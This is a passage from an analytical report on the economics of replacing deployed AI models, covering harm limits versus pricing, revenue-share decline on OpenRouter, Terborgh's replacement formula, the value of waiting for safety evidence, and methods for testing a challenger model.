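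People who prefer a limit can reply that the economists' figure comes from people who accept small risks to themselves in return for money. Here the developer keeps the $3 million and strangers bear the risk, including children who never agreed to it. The calculation also multiplies the price by a rate that hardly anyone can check. A developer that wants the cheaper model can adjust the price or the prior until the calculation favors that model, but a limit it published in advance is harder to manipulate.

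Safety engineering has long used limits. Salako and Zhao mention that one of the protection systems at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had a target of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI set a limit without a number by committing to block launches over problems such as deception, hallucination or personality, even when A/B tests look good.

Supporters of pricing reply, with good reason, that limits involve the same trade-offs but make them harder to see. No widely used model can promise zero harm, so someone has to choose a number, and will probably consider costs when choosing it. A limit can also keep the less safe model in service. Suppose a developer must be 95% confident that the rate is below 10 per 100 million. The defender passes because its upper bound is 5.3, and the challenger fails because its upper bound is 30, although the odds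 that the challenger is safer are about even. Both models would pass if the limit applied to their mean rates instead. If the challenger is in fact safer, requiring 95% confidence leads to more deaths by keeping the defender in service.

The challenger can still qualify to replace the defender. It would meet that limit after 30 million event-free conversations, which a developer can collect from a small share of its users while most stay with the defender. Some harm during the delay may be acceptable to avoid exposing everyone to a model that could be several times worse.

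For harms that happen often enough to count, pricing seems better because it lets the developer choose between two models that both pass a limit and show how the decision changes at different prices. In the example, the developer would publish the $667,000 figure and let readers judge whether a serious event costs more. Given the kinds of harm in the GPT-4o lawsuits, most would probably say it does, in which case the developer should keep the defender.

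The case for a limit is much stronger for disasters, because neither the probability of a disaster nor the price put on it is reliable enough to weigh against computing costs. A developer can apply the limit first and compare costs only among the options that meet it. If neither model meets it, the developer can still restrict access or retire the current model without replacing it, but shouldn't raise the limit so that one of the models passes.

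## Why assumptions about machine life fail for AI models

An estimate of next year's harm is enough to choose between two models today. To decide when to replace one, a developer also has to predict how its costs will change as it ages. For machines, textbooks rely on four assumptions, all of which fail for AI models: wear raises running costs, resale value falls smoothly, the challenger stays the same, and one machine supplies one unit of service.

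### Models don't wear out

A bus engine wears out with use, and its owner can observe the wear. Bitros (2008), in *The Proportionality Hypothesis in Capital Theory*, cites a 1987 study of 104 buses in which mileage and spending on maintenance and repair explained most of the variation in when the operator replaced an engine.

A model's weights are a fixed set of numbers that do not change with use. The cost of running the model depends on the price of hardware and the number of users, and neither rises because the model is old.

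Suppose a model costs $10 million a year to keep, including expected harm, and the best challenger would cost $11 million. An analyst who applies the textbook rule, assuming no wear and an unchanging challenger, would keep the old model forever. This leaves out the better models that will arrive. An analyst used to machines might instead add 15% a year for wear, which would raise the second-year cost to $11.5 million, and retire the model after one year. That increase is an error because the model doesn't wear out.

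### There is no resale value to lose

In the textbook formula, the resale value a machine loses each year is a cost to its owner. Developers seldom sell model weights, so this loss is hard to observe for an AI model. It would be a mistake to use the model's falling share of revenue in its place. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that a leading model's share of revenue on one marketplace falls by 96% in a year, which is not a measure of lost resale value.

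Suppose the analyst values a model at $20 million today and $0.8 million in a year. At 10% interest, the formula gives a cost of 20 × 1.10 − 0.8 = $21.2 million for keeping it that year, before running costs. Hardly any model would earn enough to justify that. But nobody was offering the developer $20 million for the weights, and retiring the model at once would only have ended its revenue sooner. Counting that $20 million as a cost of keeping the model makes it look most expensive in the year when it earns the most.

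The developer does get back computing capacity, which loses value on a different schedule. Zhang and colleagues note that Microsoft and Alphabet write off their servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. The value of freed capacity therefore usually falls slowly, and it may rise in a shortage.

### The challenger keeps improving

The most harmful assumption is that the challenger will not change. In the example above, if the challenger's cost fell by 20% over the next year, from $11 million to $8.8 million, the old model would become more expensive than the challenger even if its own costs stayed the same.

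Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly this happens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. They rebuilt weekly sales for 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026, using 437 archived copies of OpenRouter's web pages and, for the most recent weeks, its official data. They calculated each version's revenue by multiplying the amount of text it handled by its posted price, then divided that by the revenue of all paid versions to get its share.

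A version counted as "frontier" if its benchmark results at release put it in the top tenth of versions on sale. Because new versions take a few weeks to catch on, each decline was measured from the fourth week. The median frontier version lost half of its revenue share in the next twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty. After a year, it had about 4% of that share left. Depending on how the decline is measured, the annual loss is between 91% and 97%.

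Better rivals seem to be the main reason a version loses share. Zhang and colleagues closely examined four leading versions. While each was on sale, other developers released between 48 and 74 comparable or better models. In the four weeks after such a release, a version's share fell by about 23% on average. But it also fell by about 21% in the few months with no such release, so this comparison alone can't show that the releases caused the decline.

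The team therefore worked out which models gained the share that each version lost. They assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices have constant appeal. Under that assumption, if these versions all lose share together, customers must be moving to something else. By this method, 84% of the average first-year loss went to newer models from other developers and 14% went to the developer's own newer models. Price changes for older versions explained almost none of the loss.

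The result depends on the choice of comparison group. When the group's minimum age is between 12 and 45 weeks, rivals account for 76% to 90% of the decline, but at 52 weeks their share drops to 53%. Some old versions become slower or lose hosting companies, which is the closest thing to wear in these data. When the team excluded such versions from the comparison group, 16% of the decline came from the version itself.

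A version can lose share because its customers replace it or because their businesses shrink. In a separate check of 277 applications that buy models through OpenRouter, those that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest, so replacement inside applications accounted for the whole decline in the older versions' share.

### How long developers keep their models

Developers keep versions in service long after most of this decline has happened. Zhang and colleagues collected release and retirement dates for 141 dated versions of text models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. The median service life, estimated with a method that accounts for models still in service, was 16 months. It was 18 months for OpenAI and 10 for Google.

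Developers gave notice of retirement a median of 11 months after release. By then, the typical version's share had fallen to 2.5% of its peak, and it had earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on the marketplace. This doesn't prove that developers wait too long, because the remaining customers still need time to move.

Past service lives are also a poor guide to when a developer should retire a model, because they only show when developers chose to retire theirs. On Anthropic's list, Claude 3 Haiku stayed in service for 25 months and Claude Opus 4.1 for 12, and neither had stopped working. The 16-month median is more useful for forecasting how long a challenger will last, which a developer needs to estimate when spreading switching costs over the challenger's life.

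### What a falling share doesn't measure

OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, by changing one string in their code. The data cover neither large companies with negotiated contracts nor model developers' own chat products. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to switch more slowly. They expect use of older models to fall at least as fast in chat products as on OpenRouter, because developers usually change the default model as soon as a new one is out.

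The rate also depends heavily on what people use a model for. A frontier version's share of programming work halves in nine weeks, but its share of role-play takes 29 weeks to halve and its share of health questions takes 38. In translation, the share doesn't fall during the first year, perhaps because new customers are still adopting the version for most of that time. A company that runs a translation service would be wrong to apply the overall rate to its own model.

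A version can lose nearly all of its market share and still earn about as much as before. Suppose it earns $1 million a week in a $10 million market, a 10% share. A year later it earns $920,000, but the market has grown to $120 million, so its share is below 0.8%. Zhang and colleagues found similar proportions among versions still on sale after a year. The market's revenue grew about twelvefold, while the median version's revenue fell by only 8%. However, OpenRouter has grown faster than the largest developers. If the market had grown only as fast as those developers' revenue, the same loss of share would have cut the median version's revenue by 67% to 78%.

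A falling share therefore does not by itself mean that a model costs more to keep. The version in the example uses the same hardware as before and brings in nearly the same revenue. Its standing relative to the alternatives has changed, and the developer still has to put a dollar value on that change.

Prices give one way to estimate what a customer loses by keeping an old model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability falls by 71% a year, while developers rarely change the price of a model already on sale. A customer who spends $1 million a quarter on an old version could therefore buy the same capability for about $730,000 after one quarter and $290,000 after four. The difference is the customer's loss from staying, before any switching costs. It is less useful for estimating the developer's own costs, because prices also include profit.

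### One model can serve any number of users

A factory that needs twice as many parts needs roughly twice as many lathes, but an AI developer can serve a thousand users or a million with copies of the same weights. The developer can also use the same processors to run the old model in the morning and the new one in the afternoon.

This changes which costs a study should compare. The earlier model ties up $3.9 million of hardware a year, although only 20,000 of its million users remain. A newer model already serves a million other people on $5 million of hardware a year. Moving the 20,000 users to the newer model would add only about 2% to its hardware, or $100,000 a year. The study should therefore compare $3.9 million with $100,000, plus switching costs and any difference in harm. An analyst who treated the models as lathes would compare $3.9 million with $5 million and wrongly conclude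 that the old model is cheaper. The newer model's full cost would count only if the developer were launching it just for these users.

A developer can also replace a model for some users and keep it for others. Rajagopalan, Singh and Morton (1998), in *Capacity Expansion and Replacement in Growing Markets*, studied a problem more like this one, in which a firm with growing needs must decide how much computing equipment to buy without knowing when the next breakthrough will come. For an AI developer, the equipment is the capacity, and choosing a model largely means choosing how to use that equipment.

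One disadvantage of copies is that they all have the same faults. Lathes usually break down one at a time, but a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards works on every copy at once.

### How harm can change while the weights stay the same

A model's harm rate depends on who uses it, what they use it for and how well its safeguards work, all of which can change while the weights stay fixed. A study that assumes the first year's rate will continue may therefore be wrong about the third year, even if the first year's estimate was accurate.

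The best evidence is about which users stay with a model. If programmers leave much faster than people who use it for role-play, the remaining users will be quite different from the original ones. For example, a version's traffic might start at 90% programming and 10% role-play. If both uses grow equally across the market and the version loses share of each at the rates Zhang and colleagues measured, role-play will make up 68% of its traffic after a year.

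Suppose, with invented figures, that serious events occur at a rate of 1 per 100 million programming conversations and 20 per 100 million role-play conversations. The overall rate rises almost fivefold in a year, from 2.9 to about 14 per 100 million, because role-play makes up a larger share of conversations, although neither kind has become more dangerous.

Total harm may still fall because there are fewer conversations. If the market didn't grow, the version would have only 4% of its original traffic, and its expected harm would fall to a fifth of the original level. If the market grew twelvefold, as OpenRouter's revenue did, expected harm would rise to about 2.4 times that level. So the developer needs to know both the new mix of users and the new volume to estimate total harm.

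Nobody seems to have directly measured this effect for harm. The campaign to save GPT-4o fits the pattern, since Wu found that people most often cited trust and a continuing relationship as reasons for keeping it. However, campaigners aren't a random sample of users.

There is less evidence that old versions move into riskier uses, and the idea is still conjecture. By 2026, coding agents and general-purpose agents dominated the largest applications on OpenRouter. A model tested as a chatbot could do more damage as an agent that can delete files or send messages. But Zhang and colleagues also found that coding applications adopt new versions fastest, so old versions may do little of this work.

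Harm from misuse could also rise or fall as a model ages, though this too is conjecture. Attackers have more time to find new ways to misuse an old model, and a method that works on fixed weights will keep working until the developer blocks it some other way. But serious attackers may prefer a newer model that can help them more, so the old one might face fewer attacks, with a larger share succeeding.

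Safeguards may also become less effective with age. A filter built to recognize last year's attacks could miss this year's, especially if the developer's safety staff have moved on to newer models. Anthropic no longer updates its legacy models, although its definition of "legacy" doesn't mention the filters around them. There is no published measurement of how fast safeguards age, but a developer can track its own by repeating the test with planted harmful transcripts every quarter, including some recent kinds, and checking whether the catch rate falls.

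A factory owner gets some warning of wear from rising repair bills, but a developer may get no such warning that a model is doing more harm, because the computing bill is the same whether the model's remaining users are at little risk or great risk. The developer therefore has to re-estimate the harm rate at regular intervals, using the current mix of users.

### Measuring the defender's growing disadvantage

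Since the old model's costs may hardly change, a developer needs another way to decide how long to keep it. Each quarter, the developer can measure how much more the old model costs than the best model available at the time, counting running costs, expected harm and any loss of quality. The best model's cost can be left out of the decision because it is the same whatever the developer decides.

Let c be the cost of switching once. Suppose a newly installed model has no disadvantage in its first quarter, and that its disadvantage then grows by g each quarter. Over n quarters the disadvantages are 0, g, 2g and so on up to (n − 1)g, which add up to g × n(n − 1)/2. Dividing that sum and the switching cost by n gives

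average cost per quarter = c/n + g(n − 1)/2

Waiting longer spreads the switching cost over more quarters but adds quarters with a larger disadvantage. The average is lowest near

n = √(2c/g)

If switching costs $4 million and the disadvantage grows by $0.5 million a quarter, n = √16 = 4 quarters, so the developer should replace the model after a year.

| Quarters in service | Switching cost per quarter | Average disadvantage | Total per quarter |
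|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 million | $0 | $4.00 million |
| 2 | $2.00 million | $0.25 million | $2.25 million |
| 3 | $1.33 million | $0.50 million | $1.83 million |
| 4 | $1.00 million | $0.75 million | $1.75 million |
| 5 | $0.80 million | $1.00 million | $1.80 million |
| 6 | $0.67 million | $1.25 million | $1.92 million |

The $1.75 million is also a threshold for any model already in service. The developer should replace the model if keeping it for the coming quarter would cost more than that amount above the best available model. This is the same rule as for machines with rising costs, except that both sides of the comparison are now costs above those of the best model.

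Changes in harm affect the best interval by changing g. Suppose the old model's expected harm rises by $0.1 million a quarter because its mix of users is changing, while the best available model's falls by $0.2 million a quarter. Together, these changes raise g from $0.5 million to $0.8 million and shorten the best interval to about three quarters.

The formula tolerates fairly large errors. Someone who estimates g at half its true value gets an interval of 5.7 quarters instead of 4, and replacing the model after six quarters costs about 10% more than after four. Interest matters even less over such short periods. At 10% a year, replacing the model after four quarters is still cheapest, at about $1.80 million a quarter.

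The assumption of steady growth is harder to defend. In the price example, the customer's gap is about $270,000 after one quarter, and steady growth would bring it to nearly $1.1 million after four, more than the customer spends. The true figure is $710,000 because the gap grows more slowly each quarter. The gap also jumps when a new model arrives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, but a month after Anthropic released the next version, it had about a quarter of that share. A developer should check that steady growth roughly fits the next few quarters, and otherwise add up the disadvantages forecast for each quarter.

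### Where the method comes from

The idea goes back to Terborgh's 1949 method for machines. According to Bitros, Terborgh simplified Preinreich's endless chain of replacements by assuming that an old machine's operating costs rise at a constant rate and that new machines' operating costs fall at a constant rate. A machine's disadvantage then grows at a rate g, the sum of the two. Both rates may matter for a lathe, but an AI model's own operating costs barely rise with age, apart from changes in harm, so most of g comes from the falling costs of newer models.

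Jones sets out the two parts of the formula separately. The simplest replacement model ignores interest and resale value. It divides the purchase price by the years of service and adds the average operating cost. In the standard version of Terborgh's later method, a machine's inferiority to the newest alternative grows by the same amount g every year. Putting this inferiority into the simple model, and replacing the purchase price with the switching cost, gives the formula above. The square root comes from setting the derivative, −c/n² + g/2, to zero. Applying the formula to AI models is new to this report.

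The later method also had two variants, one in which inferiority grows slowly at first and one in which it grows quickly and then levels off. The customer's price gap looks like the second.

Terborgh's shortcuts have held up reasonably well. In *Terborgh's asset replacement formula reconsidered*, Amey (1984) corrected errors in the derivation of the original rule, compared the corrected rule with the original over a range of interest rates and rates of technological change, and found the original "remarkably robust".

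Bitros objects that the two constant rates don't account for maintenance or how hard the owner works the machine. The same objection applies to AI models, since a developer can reduce g by improving an old model's safeguards. The remedy is to estimate g separately for each option, so that "keep with new safeguards" has its own growth rate and starting cost.

Terborgh also listed cases that the method doesn't fit, and several are common in AI. One is money spent on improving the existing machine, because the formula tests only whether to keep it for one more year and an improvement may pay off over several. New safeguards for a model are a close equivalent. Another is a machine whose much better replacement is already under development and due soon, as happens whenever a developer is training its next model. Terborgh also excluded sudden failures, such as a light bulb burning out, and a catastrophic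 misuse of a model is more like that than like gradual decline. Terborgh thought the method worked best for minor investments. A developer can use it to set a normal schedule for replacing models, but should study a major or dangerous case individually.

### Replacement when technology keeps changing

Preinreich had already listed a change in the type of machine separately from ageing, and later researchers studied it in more detail. *An Empirical Model of Mainframe Computer Investment* (Cho, 2011) explains a telecommunications company's purchases by what Cho calls "technological depreciation", since physical wear matters much less for computers than for most other equipment. Mainframes are thus a better precedent for AI models than lathes are, although a company could still sell an old mainframe.

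The square-root rule gives every model the same length of service. Regnier, Sharp and Tovey (2004), in *Replacement under ongoing technological progress*, show that equal lives aren't the cheapest plan when technology keeps improving. In their examples, common replacement methods keep the first asset too long. *Equipment replacement under continuous and discontinuous technological change* combines steady improvement with periodic breakthroughs and finds that the best service life tends to be shorter than in mathematical models with only one of the two. AI has both kinds of progress, so it seems sensible to treat the square-root answer as closer to the longest reasonable interval than the shortest.

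All of these methods need a forecast of future models, but the forecast may not have to reach very far. Jones describes a result by Sethi and Chand that, in their replacement model, information about machines after a certain date would not change the first decision. A developer can look for a similar date by extending its forecast one quarter at a time and checking whether the choice for the coming quarter changes.

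### Older models of software replacement

Software doesn't wear out physically either, but researchers around 1990 argued that it gets more expensive to maintain. Barua and Mukhopadhyay (1989) worked out when to rewrite a program instead of continuing to maintain it in *A cost analysis of the software dilemma*. Gode, Barua and Mukhopadhyay (1990) extended the model in *On the Economics of the Software Replacement Problem*. They argued that maintenance costs rise because each modification makes the code more complicated, so the next one takes more work.

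Suppose a program will need M modifications in all and its owner rewrites it after m of them. The total cost is

F(m) = C(m) + R(m) + C(M − m)

where C is the cost of making a given number of modifications to fresh code and R is the cost of the rewrite. If R didn't depend on m, the best time would be exactly halfway, because that splits the work equally between two programs that are each fairly simple. But the new program has to include every feature added so far, so a later rewrite costs more. The best time is therefore before the halfway point. If the program won't be needed for long, it may be cheapest not to rewrite it at all.

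This kind of deterioration could affect the software around a model, but not the model version itself, because nobody modifies its weights. A developer may add a filter for one kind of attack, an exception for a customer the filter blocked by mistake, and further instructions to deal with the exception. If these additions make each new change harder, upkeep will rise in the way Gode and colleagues describe. That is conjecture for AI services, but a developer can check it by comparing the hours similar changes took last year and this year.

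Chan, Chung and Ho (1994), in *Timing of Software Replacement*, split the cost of maintenance into the number of requests and the effort each one takes. Replacing a program reduces the effort but not the number of requests, which depends on how quickly the business changes. Harm from an AI model can be split in much the same way, into the number of dangerous requests and how the model handles them. A better model may mishandle fewer of these requests, but people will still make them. An analyst shouldn't credit the challenger with a fall in dangerous requests without some reason to expect one.

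They also found, surprisingly, that when the number of requests grows faster, it can be better to replace the program later, because more of the work lies in the future and a later rewrite leaves the new code fresher for it. Chan, Chung and Ho (1996) refined this result in *An Economic Model to Estimate Software Rewriting and Replacement Times*, finding that in a fast-changing environment it is often best to start the rewrite later but finish it sooner. Later work, such as *A Decision Model for Software Maintenance*, accounted for uncertainty and applied the approach to a large telephone switching system.

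Gode and colleagues assumed that replacement happens instantly. Chan and colleagues accounted for the time a rewrite takes, during which the owner must still maintain the old program, and found that the rewrite should start earlier. Replacing an AI model takes time because of testing and customer notice. A developer that wants to switch after four quarters and has promised its customers six months' notice must announce the retirement after two quarters.

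The challenger also gets older while the developer tests it. If every new model is already one quarter behind the best available when it enters service, the disadvantage in each quarter is $0.5 million higher, and the lowest average cost rises from $1.75 million to $2.25 million a quarter. The best replacement interval is still four quarters, because the extra cost is the same in every quarter. Testing each model for one quarter less would save $0.5 million a quarter, provided it didn't lead the developer to deploy a more harmful model.

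## Deciding now or waiting for more evidence

The square-root formula gives a developer a normal schedule for replacing models, but it treats the costs as known. When the largest cost is harm and the safety record is short, a few months of evidence can greatly change the estimates. The option with the lowest estimated cost may then be the wrong one to take today, because committing to it gives up the chance to choose after learning more.

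Suppose a defender costs $10 million a year, including expected harm. The developer thinks there is a 70% chance that the challenger is as safe as it hopes and will cost $7 million a year, and a 30% chance that it isn't and will cost $16 million. The challenger's expected cost is 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 16 = $9.7 million a year, $300,000 less than the defender's. But if the developer replaced the defender now and never reconsidered, there would be a 30% chance that its costs would be $6 million a year higher than if it had kept the defender.

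### The value of information

The value of information is how much the expected cost falls when the developer learns something before choosing. If the developer could find out at once whether the challenger was safe, it would use the challenger if it was safe and keep the defender otherwise. Its expected cost would be 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 10 = $7.9 million, which is $1.8 million less than if it chose without that information. The developer therefore shouldn't pay more than $1.8 million for any test of the challenger's safety.

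Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test flags 80% of unsafe challengers but also 10% of safe ones, and the developer replaces the defender only if the challenger passes. The expected cost is then 0.63 × 7 + 0.06 × 16 + 0.31 × 10 = $8.47 million, so the test is worth $1.23 million, about two-thirds as much as a test that makes no mistakes. A test is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. For example, if an unsafe challenger would cost only $9 million a year, the developer would choose the challenger even if the test flagged it.

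### The value of waiting

The value of waiting is what a decision-maker gains by postponing a choice until more evidence arrives, minus any loss from the delay. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives an example. A factory costs $800 and will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10% interest, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now gains $300. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price rises has a 50% chance of an $850 gain next year. That chance is worth $386 today, so the value of waiting is $86.

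On the same figures, learning next year's price today would be worth $100. The firm loses the other $14 by getting the information a year late.

The developer in the first example could keep the defender for three months and then choose. If it knew by then whether the challenger was safe, its expected cost for the year would be 2.5 + 0.75 × 7.9 = $8.4 million, almost $1.3 million less than if it permanently replaced the defender now. However, waiting is only worthwhile if the developer uses the time to gather evidence. The factory owner will learn the market price just by waiting, but a developer that leaves the challenger unused for three months will learn hardly anything about its harm rate.

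McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out how large a margin an irreversible project needs before it is worth starting. If its benefits fluctuate but have no expected growth, the firm should wait until

benefits ÷ cost = ε ÷ (ε − 1), where ε = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

Here r is the interest rate and σ² is the variance of the benefits' annual growth rate. When r equals σ², ε is 2, and the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed this approach at book length in *Investment under Uncertainty*.

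Applying the doubling rule to AI models would be a mistake. With r and σ² both at 0.02, the required ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.2 if the benefits are likely to shrink by 5% a year, and to 1.04 if they are likely to shrink by 25%. A challenger's advantage can shrink even faster as newer models arrive, so a developer that waits for a large margin might still be waiting when the challenger becomes obsolete.

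### What a developer can undo

McDonald and Siegel point out that waiting has no value if the investor can always recover the full cost. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* shows that an option to disinvest later makes a firm more willing to invest now. A developer can often restore a retired model if it has kept the weights and the system that serves them, but it can't undo harm to users.

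Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, studies the same asymmetry in pollution policy. In his example, a $2 billion policy would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. In ten years, society will learn whether each ton of accumulated pollution does $10 or $30 of damage a year. By an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, acting now has a net benefit of $500 million. But waiting ten years and then acting only if the damage is high is worth $87 million more.

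Acting now becomes better than waiting by $162 million if the pollution disappears at 1% a year instead of 2%, or by $98 million if the government can recover 90% of the policy's cost by cancelling it later. Retiring a harmful model resembles both cases, because the harm lasts and the developer can recover much of what retirement costs.

A wider range of possible damage can strengthen the case for waiting. When Pindyck changed the two outcomes to $0 and $40, leaving the average the same, the advantage of waiting rose from $87 million to $506 million. Waiting helps when the damage turns out to be low, because society has avoided unnecessary spending, and the wider range makes that outcome better. With 90% of the cost recoverable, though, the wider range made no difference, and acting now remained the better choice.

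Suppose reports suggest a 20% chance that a model is causing $10 million of harm a quarter, and an investigation will settle the question in three months. Leaving the model in service until then means an expected $2 million of harm. Withdrawing it costs $1 million in lost service, plus $500,000 to restore it if it turns out to be safe, for an expected total of $1 million + 0.8 × $500,000 = $1.4 million. Withdrawal has the lower expected cost, so the developer should withdraw the model now.

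If restoring the model would cost $2 million, perhaps because customers would have to rewrite their applications twice, withdrawal would cost $2.6 million. It would then be better to leave the model in service during the investigation, with restrictions if they help. To be able to reverse a retirement, the developer therefore needs more than the saved weights. It also needs hardware, working safeguards and customers who can come back.

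An untested challenger can also reverse the conclusion. The $1.4 million cost of withdrawal assumes that the model's users come to no harm elsewhere. If they move to a challenger with expected harm of $1.5 million a quarter, withdrawal costs $2.9 million and the developer should keep the old model. Harm from the challenger is as permanent as harm from the old model. Early retirement makes most sense when users can switch to a model with a long record or do without the service for a while.

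Being able to restore the defender does not always justify moving every customer to the challenger now. Before switching costs, replacing the defender now and restoring it after three months if necessary would cost $8.35 million in the first example, slightly less than the $8.43 million for waiting. But waiting is cheaper if moving customers over and back costs more than $250,000.

### Switch, discard or continue

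*The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) studies when an organization should replace a prediction model after new kinds of data become available. The old training records lack the new data, so the challenger starts with few examples and improves as more arrive. At each review, the organization can switch to the challenger, discard it for good, or keep collecting data and decide later.

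They assume that the challenger's advantage per prediction follows a learning curve:

G(t) = g* − g₀ × N^(−α)

N is the number of examples collected by time t, g* is the advantage the challenger will eventually reach, g₀ is the size of its early handicap, and α is how fast it learns. An organization that needs predictions until time T and switches at time t gets the advantage G(t) for the remaining T − t periods. In the simplest version of the model, the best time to switch is when (T − t) × G(t) is largest.

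For example, suppose T is 100 weeks, one example arrives each week, and G(t) = 1 − 2/√t. The challenger matches the old model in week 4. Switching in week 9 gives a total advantage of 91 × 0.33 = 30, compared with 75 × 0.6 = 45 in week 25 and 51 × 0.71 = 36 in week 49. Week 25 is the best time to switch, so the organization should wait 21 weeks after the challenger catches up.

When an organization needs the service for a long period T, the best waiting time grows in proportion to T^(1/(1+α)). If α is ½, an organization that needs the service for eight times as long should wait about four times as long. In this version, costs determine whether to switch but not when. They also affect the timing if future gains are discounted, or if the challenger costs more to run after the switch than before it.

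An organization doesn't know the learning curve in advance, but Digalakis and colleagues prove that it can do nearly as well as if it did. Over T periods, a method that stops after on the order of T^(2/3) periods, and reliably decides whether to switch, loses at most on the order of T^(2/3) × √(log T) compared with perfect foresight. The average loss per period therefore shrinks as T grows.

The researchers tested several methods on 705,302 loans from the lending platform LendingClub. The old model used seven facts about each loan and borrower, such as income and loan size, and was trained on 189,250 loans made in 2014 and 2015. The challenger used 29 facts and was trained on loans made from 2016 onwards. Each new batch of loans was twice as large as the one before, so the first of the eight reviews came after 500 loans and the last after 127,500. At each review, the researchers used half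 the loans to train the challenger and half to test it. They repeated the process on 30 different samples.

In one scenario, a simple statistical model learned quickly but was expensive to retrain. The best time to switch was around the fourth review, after 7,500 loans. In the other, a more complex model learned slowly and was cheap to retrain. The best time to switch was around the sixth review, after 31,500 loans.

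A "greedy" method, which looked only at the challenger's current performance, gave erratic results and sometimes discarded a good challenger because the first few estimates were noisy. A single evaluation at the fourth review worked well in the first scenario but much worse in the second. The most reliable method projected the challenger's recent improvement forward, allowed for error in the estimates, and made a decision once more waiting no longer seemed worthwhile. It performed almost as well as perfect foresight would have in both scenarios.

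The test favoured switching because Digalakis and colleagues left out three variables, including the loan's interest rate, and set the switching cost to zero in both main scenarios. Omitting the variables widened the challenger's lead. The results are good evidence about how the methods behave when a challenger is worth having, but they don't show how often that is the case.

### What changes for a deployed AI model

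A model version's weights are fixed, so waiting improves only the developer's knowledge of it. With a constant advantage G, the product (T − t) × G falls with every week of delay, so a developer that knew the challenger was better should switch at once. The learning-curve formula therefore can't be used to decide how long to wait for safety evidence.

The guarantee above also relies on limited gains and losses. A bad prediction about a loan has a limited cost, and the lender eventually finds out whether the borrower repaid. But one serious event caused by a chatbot could cost more than a year's savings, and the developer may never hear of it. A lender can also compare two models on the same past loans. This doesn't work as well for chatbots, because a different answer changes the rest of the conversation.

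Still, the three choices and the spacing of the reviews also apply here. Doubling the evidence between reviews makes sense for harm rates because a few more conversations barely change an estimate based on millions.

### Cost-based rules for retraining

Other researchers have studied when to retrain a model whose accuracy declines as the world changes. Their rules compare the cost of retraining with the cost of waiting, much like the marginal-cost rule for machines.

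In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) forecast the accuracy of current and future models from the accuracy of past ones. At each step, they compare the 95th percentile of the total cost of retraining with that of keeping the current model. Their method had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets. On the seventh, which concerned flight delays, an earlier cost-based method did slightly better.

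On electricity-price data, their method retrained 0.1 times on average when retraining was expensive and 2.5 times when it was cheap. Perfect foresight would have led to no retraining in the first case and 5.6 rounds in the second. Methods that only detect changes in the data retrained equally often in both cases because they ignore the cost of retraining.

In *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, Katz (2026) proposes retraining when the expected loss from waiting one more period exceeds the cost of retraining. In simulations, the best policy in the study beat a fixed calendar in all 72 settings with changing conditions, cutting total cost by about a third. It also beat CUSUM, an established alarm that adds up small signs of trouble, in 58 of the 72, though by only 2.5% on average.

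But that policy acted when a measure of the model's staleness crossed a threshold that Katz had tuned on other simulated data, instead of using the proposed rule. The two policies that did compare expected loss with retraining cost also beat calendar-based retraining on average, but they did worse than CUSUM in most settings. A rule based on sound reasoning about costs can still perform worse than a well-tuned alarm, because its forecast of the loss may be poor.

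Katz gives two formulas for how likely it must be that a model is outdated before retraining is worthwhile. In the simulation paper, the threshold is churn ÷ (churn + wait), where churn is the cost of retraining needlessly and wait is the cost of failing to retrain. In a practitioners' article, *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026), it is churn ÷ bias, where bias is the cost of using an outdated model. If churn is $1,000 and wait and bias are each $3,000, the first threshold is 25% and the second is 33%.

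The formulas agree if "wait" means only the extra loss from the wrong choice, after subtracting the retraining cost that waiting avoids. Here this extra loss is $2,000, so both formulas give 33%. A developer pays to move its customers even when replacing the model is the right decision, so the second formula is safer with unadjusted figures.

These rules work well for problems that a developer can measure every week, such as lost accuracy, but much less well for serious harm. Regol and colleagues' method requires a history of measured error rates, and a developer that has recorded five serious events in 200 million conversations has too few to build one.

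### Three ways to gather evidence

No published study appears to compare ways of testing a replacement chatbot by cost and risk, so the figures here are illustrative. They are based on the two invented safety records and a service with 200 million conversations a year.

| Method | Main cost | What it can reveal | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Staff time and computing | Responses to situations that the developer thought to test | Almost nobody outside the company |
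| Running the challenger unseen | A second answer to each copied request | Responses to real requests, plus speed and running cost | Users whose conversations a second model processes |
| Limited release | Running two services, and any extra harm | How people react over whole conversations | Users in the release and people they affect |

Offline tests can concentrate on rare dangers. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 100,000 conversations, 10,000 simulated examples of it are about as many as would occur in a billion ordinary conversations. But the examples have to be realistic, and they have to cover the right danger, which OpenAI's tests failed to do before the April 2025 rollback.

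A developer can also send copies of real requests to the challenger while users see only the defender's answers. If serving everyone with the challenger would cost $5 million a year, copying 1% of conversations would cost about $50,000. Reviewing one in 1,000 of the 2 million copied conversations, at $5 each, would add $10,000. The developer must stop the challenger from acting on its answers, because otherwise both models might refund the same customer.

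This method can't show how a user would have replied to the challenger, because the real conversation continues from the defender's answer. It would probably miss a harmful dependence that takes months to develop.

Only a limited release can show that, and it is a slow way to measure rare events. The challenger needed 47 million more event-free conversations to match the defender's upper bound. With 10% of users, that would take more than two years, longer than the 16-month median life of a model. With 25% of users, it would take 11 months. At the mean rates, the challenger would also cause about one additional serious event over those 47 million conversations compared with the defender. Users in the limited release would bear that extra harm, while the evidence would protect everyone else.

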